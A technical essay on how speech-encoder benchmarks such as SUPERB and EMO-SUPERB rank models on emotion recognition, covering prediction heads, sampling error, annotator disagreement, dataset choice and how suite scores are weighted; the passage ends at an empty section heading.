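A linear head on averaged vectors can use only information that is linearly decodable from the average. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, argue that such heads are the wrong basis for ranking encoders. They tested nine encoders on seven tasks with two sets of heads. One set copied SUPERB's, and the other used designs taken from the research on each task. For emotion, the second set used ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker verification network that takes account of the order of the vectors and learns which moments to emphasise. It has 7.3 million parameters on a Base encoder, about 2,400 times as many as the linear head. The emotion scores are averages over ten folds, each holding out one speaker.

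| Encoder | Linear head (%) | Rank | ECAPA-TDNN head (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM Large | 75.3 | 1 | 77.4 | 2 |
| HuBERT Large | 71.3 | 2 | 71.5 | 7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 69.3 | 3 | 68.4 | 9 |
| HuBERT Base | 67.5 | 4 | 78.2 | 1 |
| WavLM Base+ | 67.1 | 5 | 72.6 | 4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 66.4 | 6 | 73.2 | 3 |
| DistilHuBERT | 65.0 | 7 | 72.4 | 5 |
| data2vec Large | 64.1 | 8 | 71.3 | 8 |
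| data2vec Base | 63.0 | 9 | 72.0 | 6 |

With the linear head, all four Large encoders beat their Base versions. With the larger head, the Base versions beat the Large ones in every pair except WavLM. DistilHuBERT, a compressed encoder with less than a tenth of the parameters of the Large models, beat data2vec Large with the linear head, and with the larger head it beat HuBERT Large and wav2vec 2.0 Large as well.

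Zaiem and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.34 between the two columns. The scores in the table give a rank correlation of 0.22 and a Pearson correlation of 0.34, so the paper seems to have swapped the two figures. Both are low. For transcription of LibriSpeech, on which most of the encoders were pretrained, the rank correlation was 0.97. It was 0.75 for speaker verification and only 0.15 for transcription of Basque.

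Chance accounts for some of the change in the emotion rankings. With the larger head, six of the nine encoders score between 71.3% and 73.2%, and their order could easily change on new recordings. But HuBERT Base gained 10.7 points and HuBERT Large gained 0.2, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The argument for small heads is that a powerful head can learn the task without much help from the encoder. Zaiem and colleagues tested this by feeding plain spectrograms, instead of an encoder's output, to a linear head and to the larger ECAPA-TDNN. The linear head reached 48.5% and ECAPA-TDNN 65.7%. On average, the encoders beat spectrograms by 19 points with the linear head but by only 7 with ECAPA-TDNN. Every encoder still beat the spectrograms with the larger head, but less of the score came from the encoder.

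Zaiem and colleagues reply that the larger head also extracts information the linear one misses. The linear head put nearly all its weight on a single high layer, while ECAPA-TDNN spread its weight over many. Yang and colleagues showed that learned weights are a poor guide to which layers are useful, but Zaiem and colleagues also tested the effect of the layers directly. For four encoders, they retrained ECAPA-TDNN with the layer weights fixed at the linear head's values, and its average accuracy fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The linear head averaged 67.5% on the same encoders, so most of the larger head's advantage came from using other layers.

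The researchers suspect that the linear head relies partly on the words, since high layers hold more linguistic information. They also tested the trained systems on two new collections without further training. On CREMA-D, which has English-speaking actors, average accuracy was 46.4% with the linear head and 49.4% with the larger one. On the non-English part of ASVP-ESD, it was 21.0% and 32.2%. Guessing among four emotions would give 25%, so the linear systems did no better than guessing on the new languages. This fits the suspicion that the linear head relies on words, but the new recordings also differed in many other ways.

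Chiu and colleagues note that a small head may miss information that the encoder stores in a complex form, while a large one makes it hard to tell whether good results come from the encoder or the head. Comparing the encoders' vectors directly, without a head, does not help much either. When Zaiem and colleagues tried this for speaker verification, the resulting ranking of encoders had a rank correlation of −0.02 with the ranking from trained heads.

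The practical answer is to run both kinds of head and trust only conclusions that hold for both. Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) did this in *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know*, which tests whether hand-built measures of pitch, energy and timing help a system detect the end of a speaker's turn. With both a linear classifier and a small neural network, the measures helped much less once the system used even the first block of layers of a speech recogniser's encoder. In the emotion table above, WavLM Large is the only encoder in the top three with both heads. Yang and colleagues accept that SUPERB's ranking applies only to its own heads, and consider combining several heads more thorough but too demanding for the whole suite.

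Even the scores in the linear column differ from SUPERB's. HuBERT Large scores 71.3% here and 67.6% in SUPERB, and WavLM Large scores 75.3% here and 68.9% in SUPERB. Both tests use the same type of head, so the gap must come from the number of folds and other training details. A tester should therefore rerun competing encoders under one protocol instead of copying their scores from another paper.

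### How large the sampling error is

A different set of test recordings would have given a slightly different accuracy. If each utterance were an independent trial, the 95% margin of error would be

margin = 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of test utterances. Over the five folds, every one of the 5,531 utterances is in the test set once. At 65% accuracy, the margin is ±1.3 points for all five folds together and ±2.8 points for the first fold alone, with its 1,085 utterances. Anyone who saves time by running one fold therefore more than doubles the margin.

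The true margin is wider because the utterances come from only ten actors and are not independent. A head that misclassifies one actor's anger will probably do so many times. If m is the number of utterances per speaker and r is the correlation between the results on two utterances from the same speaker, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. IEMOCAP has about 553 utterances per speaker, so even an illustrative correlation as small as 0.01 would multiply the variance by 6.5 and widen the margin from ±1.3 to ±3.2 points.

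Research on speech recognition has also found that confidence intervals are too narrow when they ignore dependence between utterances. In simulations for *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019), margins of error that ignored strong dependence were less than half as wide as they should have been. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) compared two recognisers on real recordings. The confidence interval for the relative difference in word error rate was 4.8 percentage points wide when the method treated utterances as independent and 7.9 when it allowed for dependence.

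The usual remedy is to resample whole speakers. Sharon and colleagues drew speakers at random from their test set, with repetition, recomputed the result 1,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Their full sample had 1,354 speakers. With IEMOCAP's ten, the method gives only a rough margin of error, and only a larger set of speakers would fix that.

Results also vary with how the data are split. Zhu and Li (2022), in *Speech Emotion Recognition with Global-Aware Fusion on Multi-scale Feature Representation*, randomly divided IEMOCAP's improvised recordings into training, validation and test sets 100 times. One system's accuracy was 69.9% with a spread of ±4.3 points, and another's was 76.1% with ±2.8. A researcher who reported only the most favourable split could raise the published accuracy by several points without improving the system.

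### Comparing two encoders on the same recordings

Two encoders that take the same test can be compared more precisely than their separate margins suggest, because an utterance that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The McNemar test uses only the utterances on which the two disagree. If b is the number that only the first encoder's system labelled correctly and c is the number that only the second's did, the statistic is

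χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a large value means that the disagreements favour one side. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the two were equally accurate. Yang and colleagues applied the test to four Large encoders on emotion.

| Pair | Accuracies (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec | 65.64 and 65.29 | 0.56 |
| HuBERT and WavLM | 67.58 and 68.87 | 0.035 |
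| HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 | 67.58 and 65.64 | 0.003 |
| HuBERT and data2vec | 67.58 and 65.29 | 0.0005 |
| WavLM and wav2vec 2.0 | 68.87 and 65.64 | below 0.0001 |
| WavLM and data2vec | 68.87 and 65.29 | below 0.0001 |

By the usual threshold of 0.05, only wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec are indistinguishable. They differ by about 19 utterances out of 5,531.

WavLM's lead over HuBERT, about 71 utterances, is less certain than its p-value of 0.035 implies. The McNemar test treats utterances as independent, but these come from only ten speakers, so the true p-value is probably higher. A strict correction for the six comparisons also lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which this pair does not meet. Other results favour WavLM, which beat HuBERT Large with both of Zaiem and colleagues' heads and with every pooling method in the table above, but all of these tests used the same ten actors.

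Statistical tests of this kind account only for the choice of test utterances, not for the choice of head or learning rate, either of which can change a score by more than the gaps between scores in this table. When two scores are close, Yang and colleagues advise against ranking the encoders and recommend testing them on more datasets and under harder conditions.

### Few labels and noisy recordings

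Yang and colleagues tested the same four Large encoders under harder conditions on phoneme recognition, speaker identification and emotion. For emotion, they cut the training data to 30 utterances per emotion and then to five, or 20 recordings in total. The test sets stayed the same. In a separate experiment, they added background noise, echo or both to the recordings.

The rankings for emotion and speaker identification stayed the same in all of these conditions, but the ranking for phoneme recognition was less stable. HuBERT and WavLM were statistically tied with 100 hours of training speech, but HuBERT did better with one hour or ten minutes, and WavLM did better with noise and echo.

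This is good evidence that the SUPERB ranking on emotion does not depend on plentiful labels or clean sound. It is weaker evidence about use in the field. Yang and colleagues added noise to both the training and test recordings, and a company that trains on clean recordings and then analyses phone calls faces a harder problem. The speakers, the four emotions and the linear head also stayed the same throughout, and changing the head reordered the encoders most.

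## Choosing emotion recordings and labels

SUPERB's emotion score depends on the voices of ten actors and on how a handful of annotators judged them. Changing the recordings, or the rule for turning the annotators' judgements into correct answers, changes an encoder's score and sometimes its rank.

### IEMOCAP and its four classes

Busso, Bulut and colleagues (2008) designed *IEMOCAP* to be closer to conversation than the isolated sentences of earlier corpora. They recorded seven professional actors and three drama students in five pairs, each a woman and a man. The pairs rehearsed three short plays and improvised from a list of scenarios. In one scenario, an airline employee tries to calm a furious passenger who learns that the airline will pay $50 for a lost bag worth more than $150. The material was meant to elicit happiness, anger, sadness, frustration and a neutral state.

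IEMOCAP has about 12 hours of speech, cut into 10,039 utterances. At least three annotators chose an emotion for each utterance, from a list that included excitement, fear, surprise and disgust, and rated it on numerical scales. According to *EMO-SUPERB*, they watched video clips in order, so a label may reflect a facial expression or the previous line of dialogue, which an encoder that receives only the sound of one utterance doesn't have. According to *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), IEMOCAP had six annotators, while MSP-Podcast, a corpus of natural speech, had 1,998 even after the removal of everyone who had rated fewer than 30 clips. A head trained on IEMOCAP may partly learn the habits of those six people.

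Most tests on IEMOCAP use the same four classes as SUPERB and count "excited" as happy. This leaves 5,531 utterances, of which 1,708 are neutral, 1,636 happy and about 1,100 each sad and angry. Nearly two-thirds of the "happy" utterances were originally labeled "excited". These tests drop the other 45% of the corpus, including about 2,500 utterances with no majority label. They also drop frustration, which Busso and his team had added because it matters in applications, and with it the recordings most relevant to detecting annoyed callers.

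Small changes to this recipe can change the score a lot. Antoniou and colleagues report that a system by Zhu and Li reached 81.2% on the improvised scenes alone, 71.4% on the scripted scenes alone and 73.7% on both. All three tests used random splits, with the same speakers in training and testing, and replaced "happy" with "excited" instead of merging the two. When Antoniou and colleagues retrained the system with the two classes merged and tested it on unseen speakers, it reached 63.8%.

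### Fixed sentences and natural speech

IEMOCAP falls between scripted corpora, in which actors speak the same few sentences in every emotion, and natural corpora, in which people speak for their own reasons and annotators judge the emotion afterwards.

| Corpus | Speakers | Size | Speech | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 actors | 12 hours | Rehearsed plays and improvised scenes | At least 3 annotators per utterance, with video |
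| CREMA-D | 91 actors | 5 hours | 12 fixed sentences in 6 emotions | At least 6 annotators per clip, who rated voice, face and both separately |
| RAVDESS | 24 actors | 7,356 files | Fixed sentences | The emotion the actor had to portray |
| MSP-Podcast (2025 release) | Over 3,641 | 409 hours | Podcasts | At least 5 annotators per clip |

Fixed sentences use the same words for every emotion, so a model can't identify the emotion from the words. The drawback is that the emotion is less realistic. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* that actors with set sentences often produce exaggerated or stereotypical emotion.

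CREMA-D also shows that one clip can have several correct labels: the emotion the actor intended, the one listeners hear in the voice alone, and the one they perceive when they also see the face. The voice-only ratings are the fair choice for a speech model, which receives only the audio. *EMO-SUPERB* uses them and reports that many earlier papers used the audio-visual ratings or did not state which they used.

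MSP-Podcast is the largest natural corpus in English. Its makers searched for podcasts on emotional topics, removed music, noise and overlapping voices, and used emotion recognition models to pick out clips likely to express a wanted emotion, so the clips are not a random sample of everyday speech. Without the model-based selection, most clips would probably be neutral, but it may also favour emotion that existing models can already detect. Podcast speakers also know they have an audience. A good score on MSP-Podcast is still better evidence of how a model will do in real use than a good score on IEMOCAP, though noisy phone calls are harder.

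### When annotators disagree

Annotators often hear different emotions in the same clip, so the tester has to decide which label counts as correct. Suppose three annotators label four clips, and two models each give one answer per clip.

| Clip | Annotators' votes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angry, angry, angry | angry | angry |
| 2 | angry, angry, sad | sad | angry |
| 3 | neutral, neutral, sad | neutral | neutral |
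| 4 | angry, sad, neutral | sad | happy |

The usual rule takes the majority label and drops clips without one, which removes clip 4, and model B wins. If any emotion that an annotator chose counts as correct, clip 4 stays and model A wins. If each answer gets credit equal to the share of annotators who agree with it, the models tie.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label, clip 4 dropped | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
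| Any annotator's choice counts | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Credit by share of votes | 58% | 58% |

The majority rule makes the test easier by removing the hardest clips, which a system in use cannot skip. The "any choice" rule is lenient, since three of the four possible answers to clip 4 are correct. Some researchers train on the ambiguous clips, as *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) did with the MSP-Podcast clips marked "No Agreement".

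The EMO-SUPERB method trains on the full distribution of annotators' votes. If five annotators choose neutral, angry, angry, sad and sad, the target is 0.2 neutral, 0.4 angry, 0.4 sad and 0 happy. For scoring, every emotion whose share of the votes exceeds 1/C, where C is the number of emotions, is part of the correct answer. With four emotions the threshold is 0.25, so the correct answer is "angry and sad". A model that outputs 0.35 for each of these and less than 0.25 for each of the others is scored as right, while one that outputs 0.45 for neutral and 0.45 for happy is scored as wrong.

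The threshold is stricter in some corpora than in others. MSP-Podcast has eight emotions and usually five or six annotators, so the threshold is 0.125 and an emotion needs only one vote to meet it. CREMA-D has six emotions and about ten annotators per clip, so the threshold is 0.167 and an emotion needs two votes.

Annotators sometimes type a description, such as "Slightly Angry, calm", instead of choosing a label. EMO-SUPERB used GPT-4 Turbo to adjust the vote shares in MSP-Podcast's training data to reflect these descriptions. The average score rose slightly, from 0.298 to 0.307, and all 15 encoders improved.

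### Categories or scales

Annotators can also rate emotion on scales. MSP-Podcast has seven-point scales for arousal (calm to active), valence (negative to positive) and dominance (weak to strong). Anger and excitement are both high in arousal and differ mainly in valence. Scales suit mild or mixed emotion that fits no category, but a call centre that needs to flag angry callers must choose a cut-off score.

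The usual metric for scales is the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 s_xy / (s_x² + s_y² + (m_x − m_y)²)

Here x is the model's ratings, y the annotators' average ratings, s_xy their covariance, s² the variances and m the means. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC penalises a model whose ratings are consistently too high. If annotators rate three clips 2, 4 and 6 and the model gives them 3, 5 and 7, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the CCC is 0.84.

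### Splits and metrics

On IEMOCAP, a test speaker's voice can leak into the training data even when that speaker's own clips are held out, because the actors talk over each other and one actor's clips often contain the partner's voice. The *EMO-SUPERB* splits therefore keep both partners in the same set. The ten-fold scheme that Antoniou and colleagues recommend holds out one test speaker and one validation speaker in each fold, which avoids the leak only if those two are partners.

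Two kinds of accuracy have confusing names. "Weighted accuracy" is plain accuracy, while "unweighted accuracy" is the average of the accuracies on each emotion. On the usual IEMOCAP set, a system that always answers "neutral" gets 31% weighted accuracy and 25% unweighted accuracy. The difference grows as the emotions become less evenly represented, so a tester should report both.

EMO-SUPERB and the recent challenges on MSP-Podcast use macro-F1, the average of each emotion's F1 score, as their metric. The F1 score for anger, for example, is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of angry clips that the model labels angry) and precision (the share of clips the model labels angry that are angry).

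Precision depends on how common an emotion is. Suppose a model finds 80% of angry clips and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In a test set balanced over eight emotions, 53% of its "angry" answers are right. If 2% of calls are angry, only 14% are right. Anyone planning to use such a model should recompute precision for the mix of emotions they expect.

### Whether the IEMOCAP ranking holds elsewhere

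EMO-SUPERB trained prediction heads on 15 frozen self-supervised encoders and six datasets. Four datasets are acted: IEMOCAP, CREMA-D, MSP-IMPROV (12 actors in English) and NNIME (43 actors in Mandarin). The other two are podcast recordings, MSP-Podcast in English and BIIC-Podcast in Mandarin. EMO-SUPERB kept all the original emotions, so its IEMOCAP scores are very different from SUPERB's. HuBERT Large has an accuracy of 67.6% in SUPERB and a macro-F1 of 0.337 in EMO-SUPERB.

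The team did not publish rank correlations, but they can be calculated from its scores. The third column below gives the correlation with the IEMOCAP ranking for all 15 encoders, and the fourth gives it for only the five that did best on IEMOCAP: wav2vec 2.0 Robust, HuBERT, WavLM, data2vec and XLS-R-1B.

| Dataset | Speech | ρ with IEMOCAP, all 15 | ρ with IEMOCAP, top five | Best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
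| MSP-IMPROV | Acted, English | 0.97 | 0.60 | WavLM |
| MSP-Podcast | Natural, English | 0.84 | 0.31 | WavLM |
| NNIME | Acted, Mandarin | 0.80 | −0.31 | WavLM and XLS-R-1B (tied) |
| CREMA-D | Acted, English | 0.76 | −0.30 | XLS-R-1B |
| BIIC-Podcast | Natural, Mandarin | 0.66 | −0.70 | XLS-R-1B |

IEMOCAP separates strong encoders from weak ones fairly well, but it is poor at identifying the best of the strong ones. The top encoder on IEMOCAP, wav2vec 2.0 Robust, did not rank first on any of the other five datasets and came eighth on BIIC-Podcast. The top five on IEMOCAP scored between 0.329 and 0.339, so their order may be due to chance. The high correlations in the third column are largely due to older encoders that do badly on every dataset.

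IEMOCAP rankings can also be misleading for models in the middle of the table. The original wav2vec 2.0 Large ranks 11th on IEMOCAP, behind APC, an encoder with about 1% as many parameters. On CREMA-D, wav2vec 2.0 Large ranks fifth and beats APC by six points.

The rankings are less certain because the team used one learning rate throughout, and a learning-rate search can reverse the order of two encoders. The team also ran each test only once, although repeated runs on small encoders varied by less than 1%. XLS-R-1B has the highest average over all conditions, 0.3835, but WavLM and HuBERT are within 0.0003 of it, so the three are effectively tied.

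*Evaluating Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Atmaja and Sasou, 2022) reports a similar result from testing 19 encoders with a SUPERB-style linear head on five datasets. UniSpeech-SAT Base+ had the best class-balanced accuracy on IEMOCAP, while WavLM Large was best on MSP-IMPROV, MSP-Podcast, the video corpus CMU-MOSEI and the Japanese corpus JTES. WavLM Large, UniSpeech-SAT Large and HuBERT Large performed best overall, with negligible differences between them.

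With only five datasets, Atmaja and Sasou's significance tests had little power to tell systems apart. In one test, two systems had to differ by more than 13 places in average rank, out of 20, to count as significantly different. By that standard, even HuBERT Base did not clearly beat a plain spectrogram. Atmaja and Sasou consider the test unreliable here and rely on effect sizes instead.

Both studies support using IEMOCAP to discard weak encoders and then comparing the remaining ones on recordings close to the intended use.

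### The 80.77% figure

*EMO-SUPERB* opens by stating that 80.77% of emotion-recognition papers give results that nobody can reproduce, and cites Antoniou and colleagues. Their paper does not contain this figure. It probably comes from their two tables of published IEMOCAP results, which have 26 rows in total, and their list of five systems whose results they could reproduce. That leaves 21 of the 26 rows, or 80.77%.

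The problem is real, but the figure of "80.77% of papers" is misleading, because several rows belong to the same paper and Antoniou and colleagues tried to reproduce only nine systems. Three of the four failures had code that would not run. The fourth was the Zhu and Li system, whose results they reproduced under its own protocol but not under theirs. A fairer summary is that five of nine systems with public code passed and most of the others remained untested.

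### Gender gaps

An overall score can also hide large differences between groups of speakers. In *Emo-bias* (2024), Lin, Wu and colleagues trained 96 emotion recognisers, pairing each of the six EMO-SUPERB datasets with each of the 15 encoders and a spectrogram baseline, and computed F1 separately for women and men. The overall gap was small and usually in women's favour, but the gaps for individual emotions were much larger. On BIIC-Podcast, the average macro-F1 was 1.7 points higher for women, while F1 was 29 points higher for women on "happy" and 25 points higher for men on "neutral".

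The gaps between women and men varied much more with the dataset than with the encoder. For every encoder trained on BIIC-Podcast, the largest gap in women's favour was on "happy". The gaps were larger where the training labels differed more between women and men, especially in the acted corpora. They had little or no relation to differences in how the encoders represent female and male voices. Choosing another encoder is therefore unlikely to close the gaps, and balancing the training labels is more promising.

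Part of the gap may come from F1 itself. If annotators label women's clips "happy" more often than men's, precision on "happy" will be higher for women even when the model is equally good at recognizing happiness in women and men. A tester should therefore also compare recall for each emotion, which does not depend on how common the emotion is.

### Natural speech in 2025 and 2026

Recognizing emotion in natural speech remains difficult. In the competition described in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025), 93 teams worked with MSP-Podcast. The test for emotion categories had 3,200 clips, balanced over eight emotions. According to *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025), a single system with a macro-F1 just above 0.4 beat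 95% of the submissions. Random guessing would score about 0.125.

Even this test was easier than real use, because the organisers left out clips on which annotators did not agree (*MATER*, 2025). The best systems combined models of the sound with models of the words, so their scores do not measure how well a system recognises emotion from the voice alone.

EMO-SUPERB is still in use. *AffectCodec* (2026), a paper on compressing speech while preserving its emotion, uses the benchmark to test how much emotion remains after compression. EMO-SUPERB's six datasets contain about 414 hours of speech, 3% of it from IEMOCAP.

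All of these tests assign one answer to a whole clip, which works poorly when a caller starts politely and ends up shouting. Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues (2026) present MSP-Conversation, a corpus of more than 70 hours of conversation. Annotators rated the emotion continuously as they listened, so a model tested on the corpus has to follow the emotion as it changes.

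## Checking whether suite scores predict paralinguistic scores for encoders

Someone who cannot run an emotion test on every encoder has to rely on overall scores or on transcription results, which nearly every paper on encoders reports. Published results are enough to check how well each predicts emotion accuracy.

### How much emotion counts in the SUPERB score

SUPERB's tasks use different metrics, so nobody can simply average them. Feng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SUPERB @ SLT 2022*, the report on a competition for speech encoders, put them on a common scale with the SUPERB score:

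score(u) = (1000 / |T|) × Σ_t (1 / |I_t|) × Σ_i [s_ti(u) − s_ti(baseline)] / [s_ti(best) − s_ti(baseline)]

Here u is the encoder, |T| is the number of tasks, and |I_t| is the number of metrics for task t, which is one for most tasks. The baseline uses a plain spectrogram in place of an encoder, and "best" is the top result on the SUPERB leaderboard on 15 October 2021. An encoder no better than the spectrogram scores 0, and one that equals the best result on every task scores 1,000. The reference points never change, so later encoders can score above 1,000.

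With ten tasks, each one contributes 100 of the 1,000 points between the baseline and the best result. In the 2021 results of Yang and colleagues, the spectrogram baseline reached 35.39% accuracy on emotion and the best encoder, HuBERT Large, reached 67.62%, a range of 32.23 percentage points. wav2vec 2.0 Large reached 65.64%. HuBERT Large's lead of 1.98 percentage points over it is 6% of the range, which adds about 6 points to the suite score.

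A percentage point counts for more on tasks where the best result is close to the baseline. Feng and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they held that a small gain should count for more when gains are hard to make. The values below use the 2021 results as reference points.

| Task | Spectrogram (%) | Best encoder in 2021 (%) | SUPERB points per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification, accuracy | About 0 | 90.33 | 1.1 |
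| Phoneme recognition, phone error rate | 82.01 | 3.53 | 1.3 |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 35.39 | 67.62 | 3.1 |
| Speech recognition, word error rate | 23.18 | 3.62 | 5.1 |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 9.56 | 5.11 | 22.5 |

Cutting the speaker verification error from 6% to 5% therefore adds as much to the suite score as raising emotion accuracy from 60% to about 67%. An encoder could lose several points of emotion accuracy and make up for it with a modest gain in verification.

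Researchers also use the name "SUPERB score" for averages over different sets of tasks. HuBERT Base scores 784 on the competition's private recordings, 815 on the ten original tasks and 870 on a set of four tasks. Emotion counts for a quarter of the four-task score, compared with a tenth of the ten-task score. Two SUPERB scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same tasks, recordings and reference points.

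### Whether the overall score ranks encoders by emotion

The competition's private recordings allow a direct check. Feng and colleagues hired 60 people to make these new test recordings, and the competition's participants did not have access to them. WavLM Base+ scored 243 points higher overall than HuBERT Base (1,027 against 784), but its emotion accuracy was almost three percentage points lower (57.42% against 60.16%).

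That emotion gap could be chance. Every emotion accuracy in the results is a multiple of 1/364, so the private emotion test probably had 364 recordings, and the two encoders' correct counts differ by ten. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error for a test that size is about ±5 points. The result still shows that an encoder can have a 243-point lead without a measurable lead on emotion.

Across the 18 encoders with complete results, the overall score and emotion accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.70. Part of this correlation arises because emotion is one of the ten tasks in the overall score. Subtracting each encoder's emotion points from its total lowers the correlation to 0.57. The other nine tasks therefore predict emotion accuracy moderately well. They can separate the weakest encoders from the strongest but are unreliable for comparing two encoders with similar totals.

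Removing emotion hardly changes the overall ranking, though. The ranking of the 18 encoders on the other nine tasks has a rank correlation of 0.96 with their ranking on all ten. Emotion has too little weight to move most encoders by more than a place or two.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this kind of redundancy in *MiniSUPERB*, a substitute for SUPERB that needs less computation, so researchers can run it while developing a model. They cut the training data to a tenth, stored the encoder's output so that it processed each recording only once, and reduced the computation by about 97%. Their smallest version has only two tasks, speech recognition and speaker identification. Its ranking of ten encoders and a spectrogram had a rank correlation of 0.954 with the ranking on the original ten SUPERB tasks. Swapping five separate pairs of neighbours in a ranking of 11 would produce that figure.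 Adding noise removal and speech separation gave a correlation of 0.982 with the competition's ranking.

Neither version contains an emotion task. MiniSUPERB is evidence that transcription and speaker identification predict the average score across ten tasks, but not that they predict emotion scores. An average of ten tasks can be easy to predict even if one of the ten is not, as the private recordings show. Someone who uses MiniSUPERB to develop an encoder for emotion recognition would have to add an emotion task.

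### Transcription against emotion for 14 encoders

Transcription results are even easier to find than overall scores. The 2021 SUPERB results include a word error rate (without a language model) and an emotion accuracy for each of 14 pretrained encoders. HuBERT Large, wav2vec 2.0 Large, HuBERT Base, wav2vec 2.0 Base and DeCoAR 2.0 rank first to fifth on both tasks, in that order. The two rankings agree much less for the other nine encoders.

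| Encoder | Word error rate (%) | Rank | Emotion accuracy (%) | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 15.86 | 6 | 59.79 | 7 | 1 |
| vq-wav2vec | 17.71 | 7 | 58.24 | 11 | 16 |
| TERA | 18.17 | 8 | 56.27 | 13 | 25 |
| modified CPC | 20.18 | 9 | 60.96 | 6 | 9 |
| NPC | 20.20 | 10 | 59.08 | 10 | 0 |
| VQ-APC | 21.20 | 11 | 59.66 | 8 | 9 |
| APC | 21.28 | 12 | 59.33 | 9 | 9 |
| Mockingjay | 22.82 | 13 | 50.28 | 14 | 1 |
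| PASE+ | 25.11 | 14 | 57.86 | 12 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 74, all of it from these nine. For the 14 encoders,

ρ = 1 − 6 × 74 / (14 × 195) = 0.84

and for the nine alone, where every d stays the same,

ρ = 1 − 6 × 74 / (9 × 80) = 0.38

The two calculations contain the same 13 disagreements, but the first gives a higher result because the five strong encoders add many easy comparisons. The 14 encoders form 91 pairs, and in 78 of them the better transcriber is also better at emotion. But 45 of the pairs match one of the top five against one of the other nine, and the top-five encoder is better on both tasks in all of them. Among the other nine, the better transcriber is better at emotion in only 23 of 36 pairs, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

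Statisticians know this as the effect of a wide range. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more schooling. Within one class, shoe size is a poor predictor of reading ability. Among encoders, network size and the amount of pretraining probably play the role of age. The two best encoders have over 300 million parameters and were trained on 60,000 hours of speech, while most of the weaker nine have fewer than 35 million parameters and were trained on 960 hours or less. Scale improves nearly every score, so transcription and emotion scores rise together across generations of encoders.

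Buyers usually choose among a few recent encoders with similar transcription scores, and rarely between a 2019 encoder and a current one, so the correlation that matters is the one among those recent encoders. The EMO-SUPERB results showed that the top encoders on IEMOCAP behave similarly when the corpus changes.

The correlation of 0.38 is uncertain because it comes from only nine encoders. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty, so the true relation could be much stronger or absent. The result also depends on how transcription is measured. With phone error rate instead of word error rate, the correlation with emotion rises to 0.92 for all 14 encoders and 0.70 for the nine.

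The prediction heads may explain part of the difference. SUPERB uses a linear head for both phoneme recognition and emotion, so both scores depend on how easily information can be read out of the vectors. Its speech recognition head is a two-layer recurrent network with 1,024 units per layer, which can do a lot of processing itself. With that head, even a spectrogram reaches a word error rate of 23.18%, better than the encoder PASE+. Phone error rate is therefore probably a better quick guide to a SUPERB emotion score than word error rate, though some of its advantage may come from the shared type of head rather than the encoder.

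### data2vec, a counterexample among large encoders

Even phone error rate can be misleading. The 2024 SUPERB paper by Yang and colleagues compares four encoders, each with a little over 310 million parameters.

| Encoder | Phone error rate (%) | Emotion accuracy (%) | Speaker identification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| data2vec Large | 2.55 | 65.29 | 76.77 |
| WavLM Large | 3.22 | 68.87 | 95.49 |
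| HuBERT Large | 3.29 | 67.58 | 90.33 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 4.75 | 65.64 | 86.15 |

data2vec Large has the lowest phone error rate and the lowest accuracy on both emotion and speaker identification. The rank correlation between phone error rate and emotion is −0.2 for these four. On emotion, data2vec Large is effectively tied with wav2vec 2.0 Large, but the speaker result is much clearer. data2vec Large trails even HuBERT Base, an encoder with less than a third of its parameters, which reached 81.42%. (Another table in the same paper gives data2vec Large 79.24%, which would still be last.)

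The likely cause is that data2vec's upper layers discard information about the speaker. Transcription is easier if the word "yes" produces similar vectors whoever says it. In Yang and colleagues' tests of single layers, data2vec Large showed this pattern most strongly. A head using only its final layer recognised phonemes with an error rate of 2.58% but identified the speaker only 7.38% of the time. HuBERT's final layers show the same tendency less strongly, and wav2vec 2.0 Large separates words from speaker less well than HuBERT in every layer.

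SUPERB's speaker head uses a weighted sum over layers, so it can recover much of the speaker information missing from the final layer. This raises data2vec Large from 7% to 77%. Many systems use only the final layer and would lose almost all of the speaker information, but the encoder's SUPERB score would not show this.

An encoder can also score well by discarding information about the speaker. SUPERB's voice conversion task requires a system to re-create a sentence in another person's voice, so any trace of the original speaker is a flaw. Data2vec Base, data2vec Large and CoBERT Base score best on that task. Among the Base-sized encoders that Yang and colleagues compare, CoBERT and data2vec have the lowest phone error rates but identify speakers only 72.66% and 70.21% of the time. WavLM Base and HuBERT Base have higher phone error rates but reach 84.51% and 81.42%. Discarding speaker information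 therefore raises an encoder's score on one of the 15 tasks in the average and lowers it on three others.

The same layers may also discard emotion, since pitch and voice quality reflect both who is speaking and how the person feels, but this is less certain. Both data2vec encoders also came last on emotion when Zaiem and colleagues used linear heads, but they caught up with several others with a larger head. Some of the emotion information therefore seems to survive in a form that a linear head misses.

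### What happens when an encoder gets better at transcription

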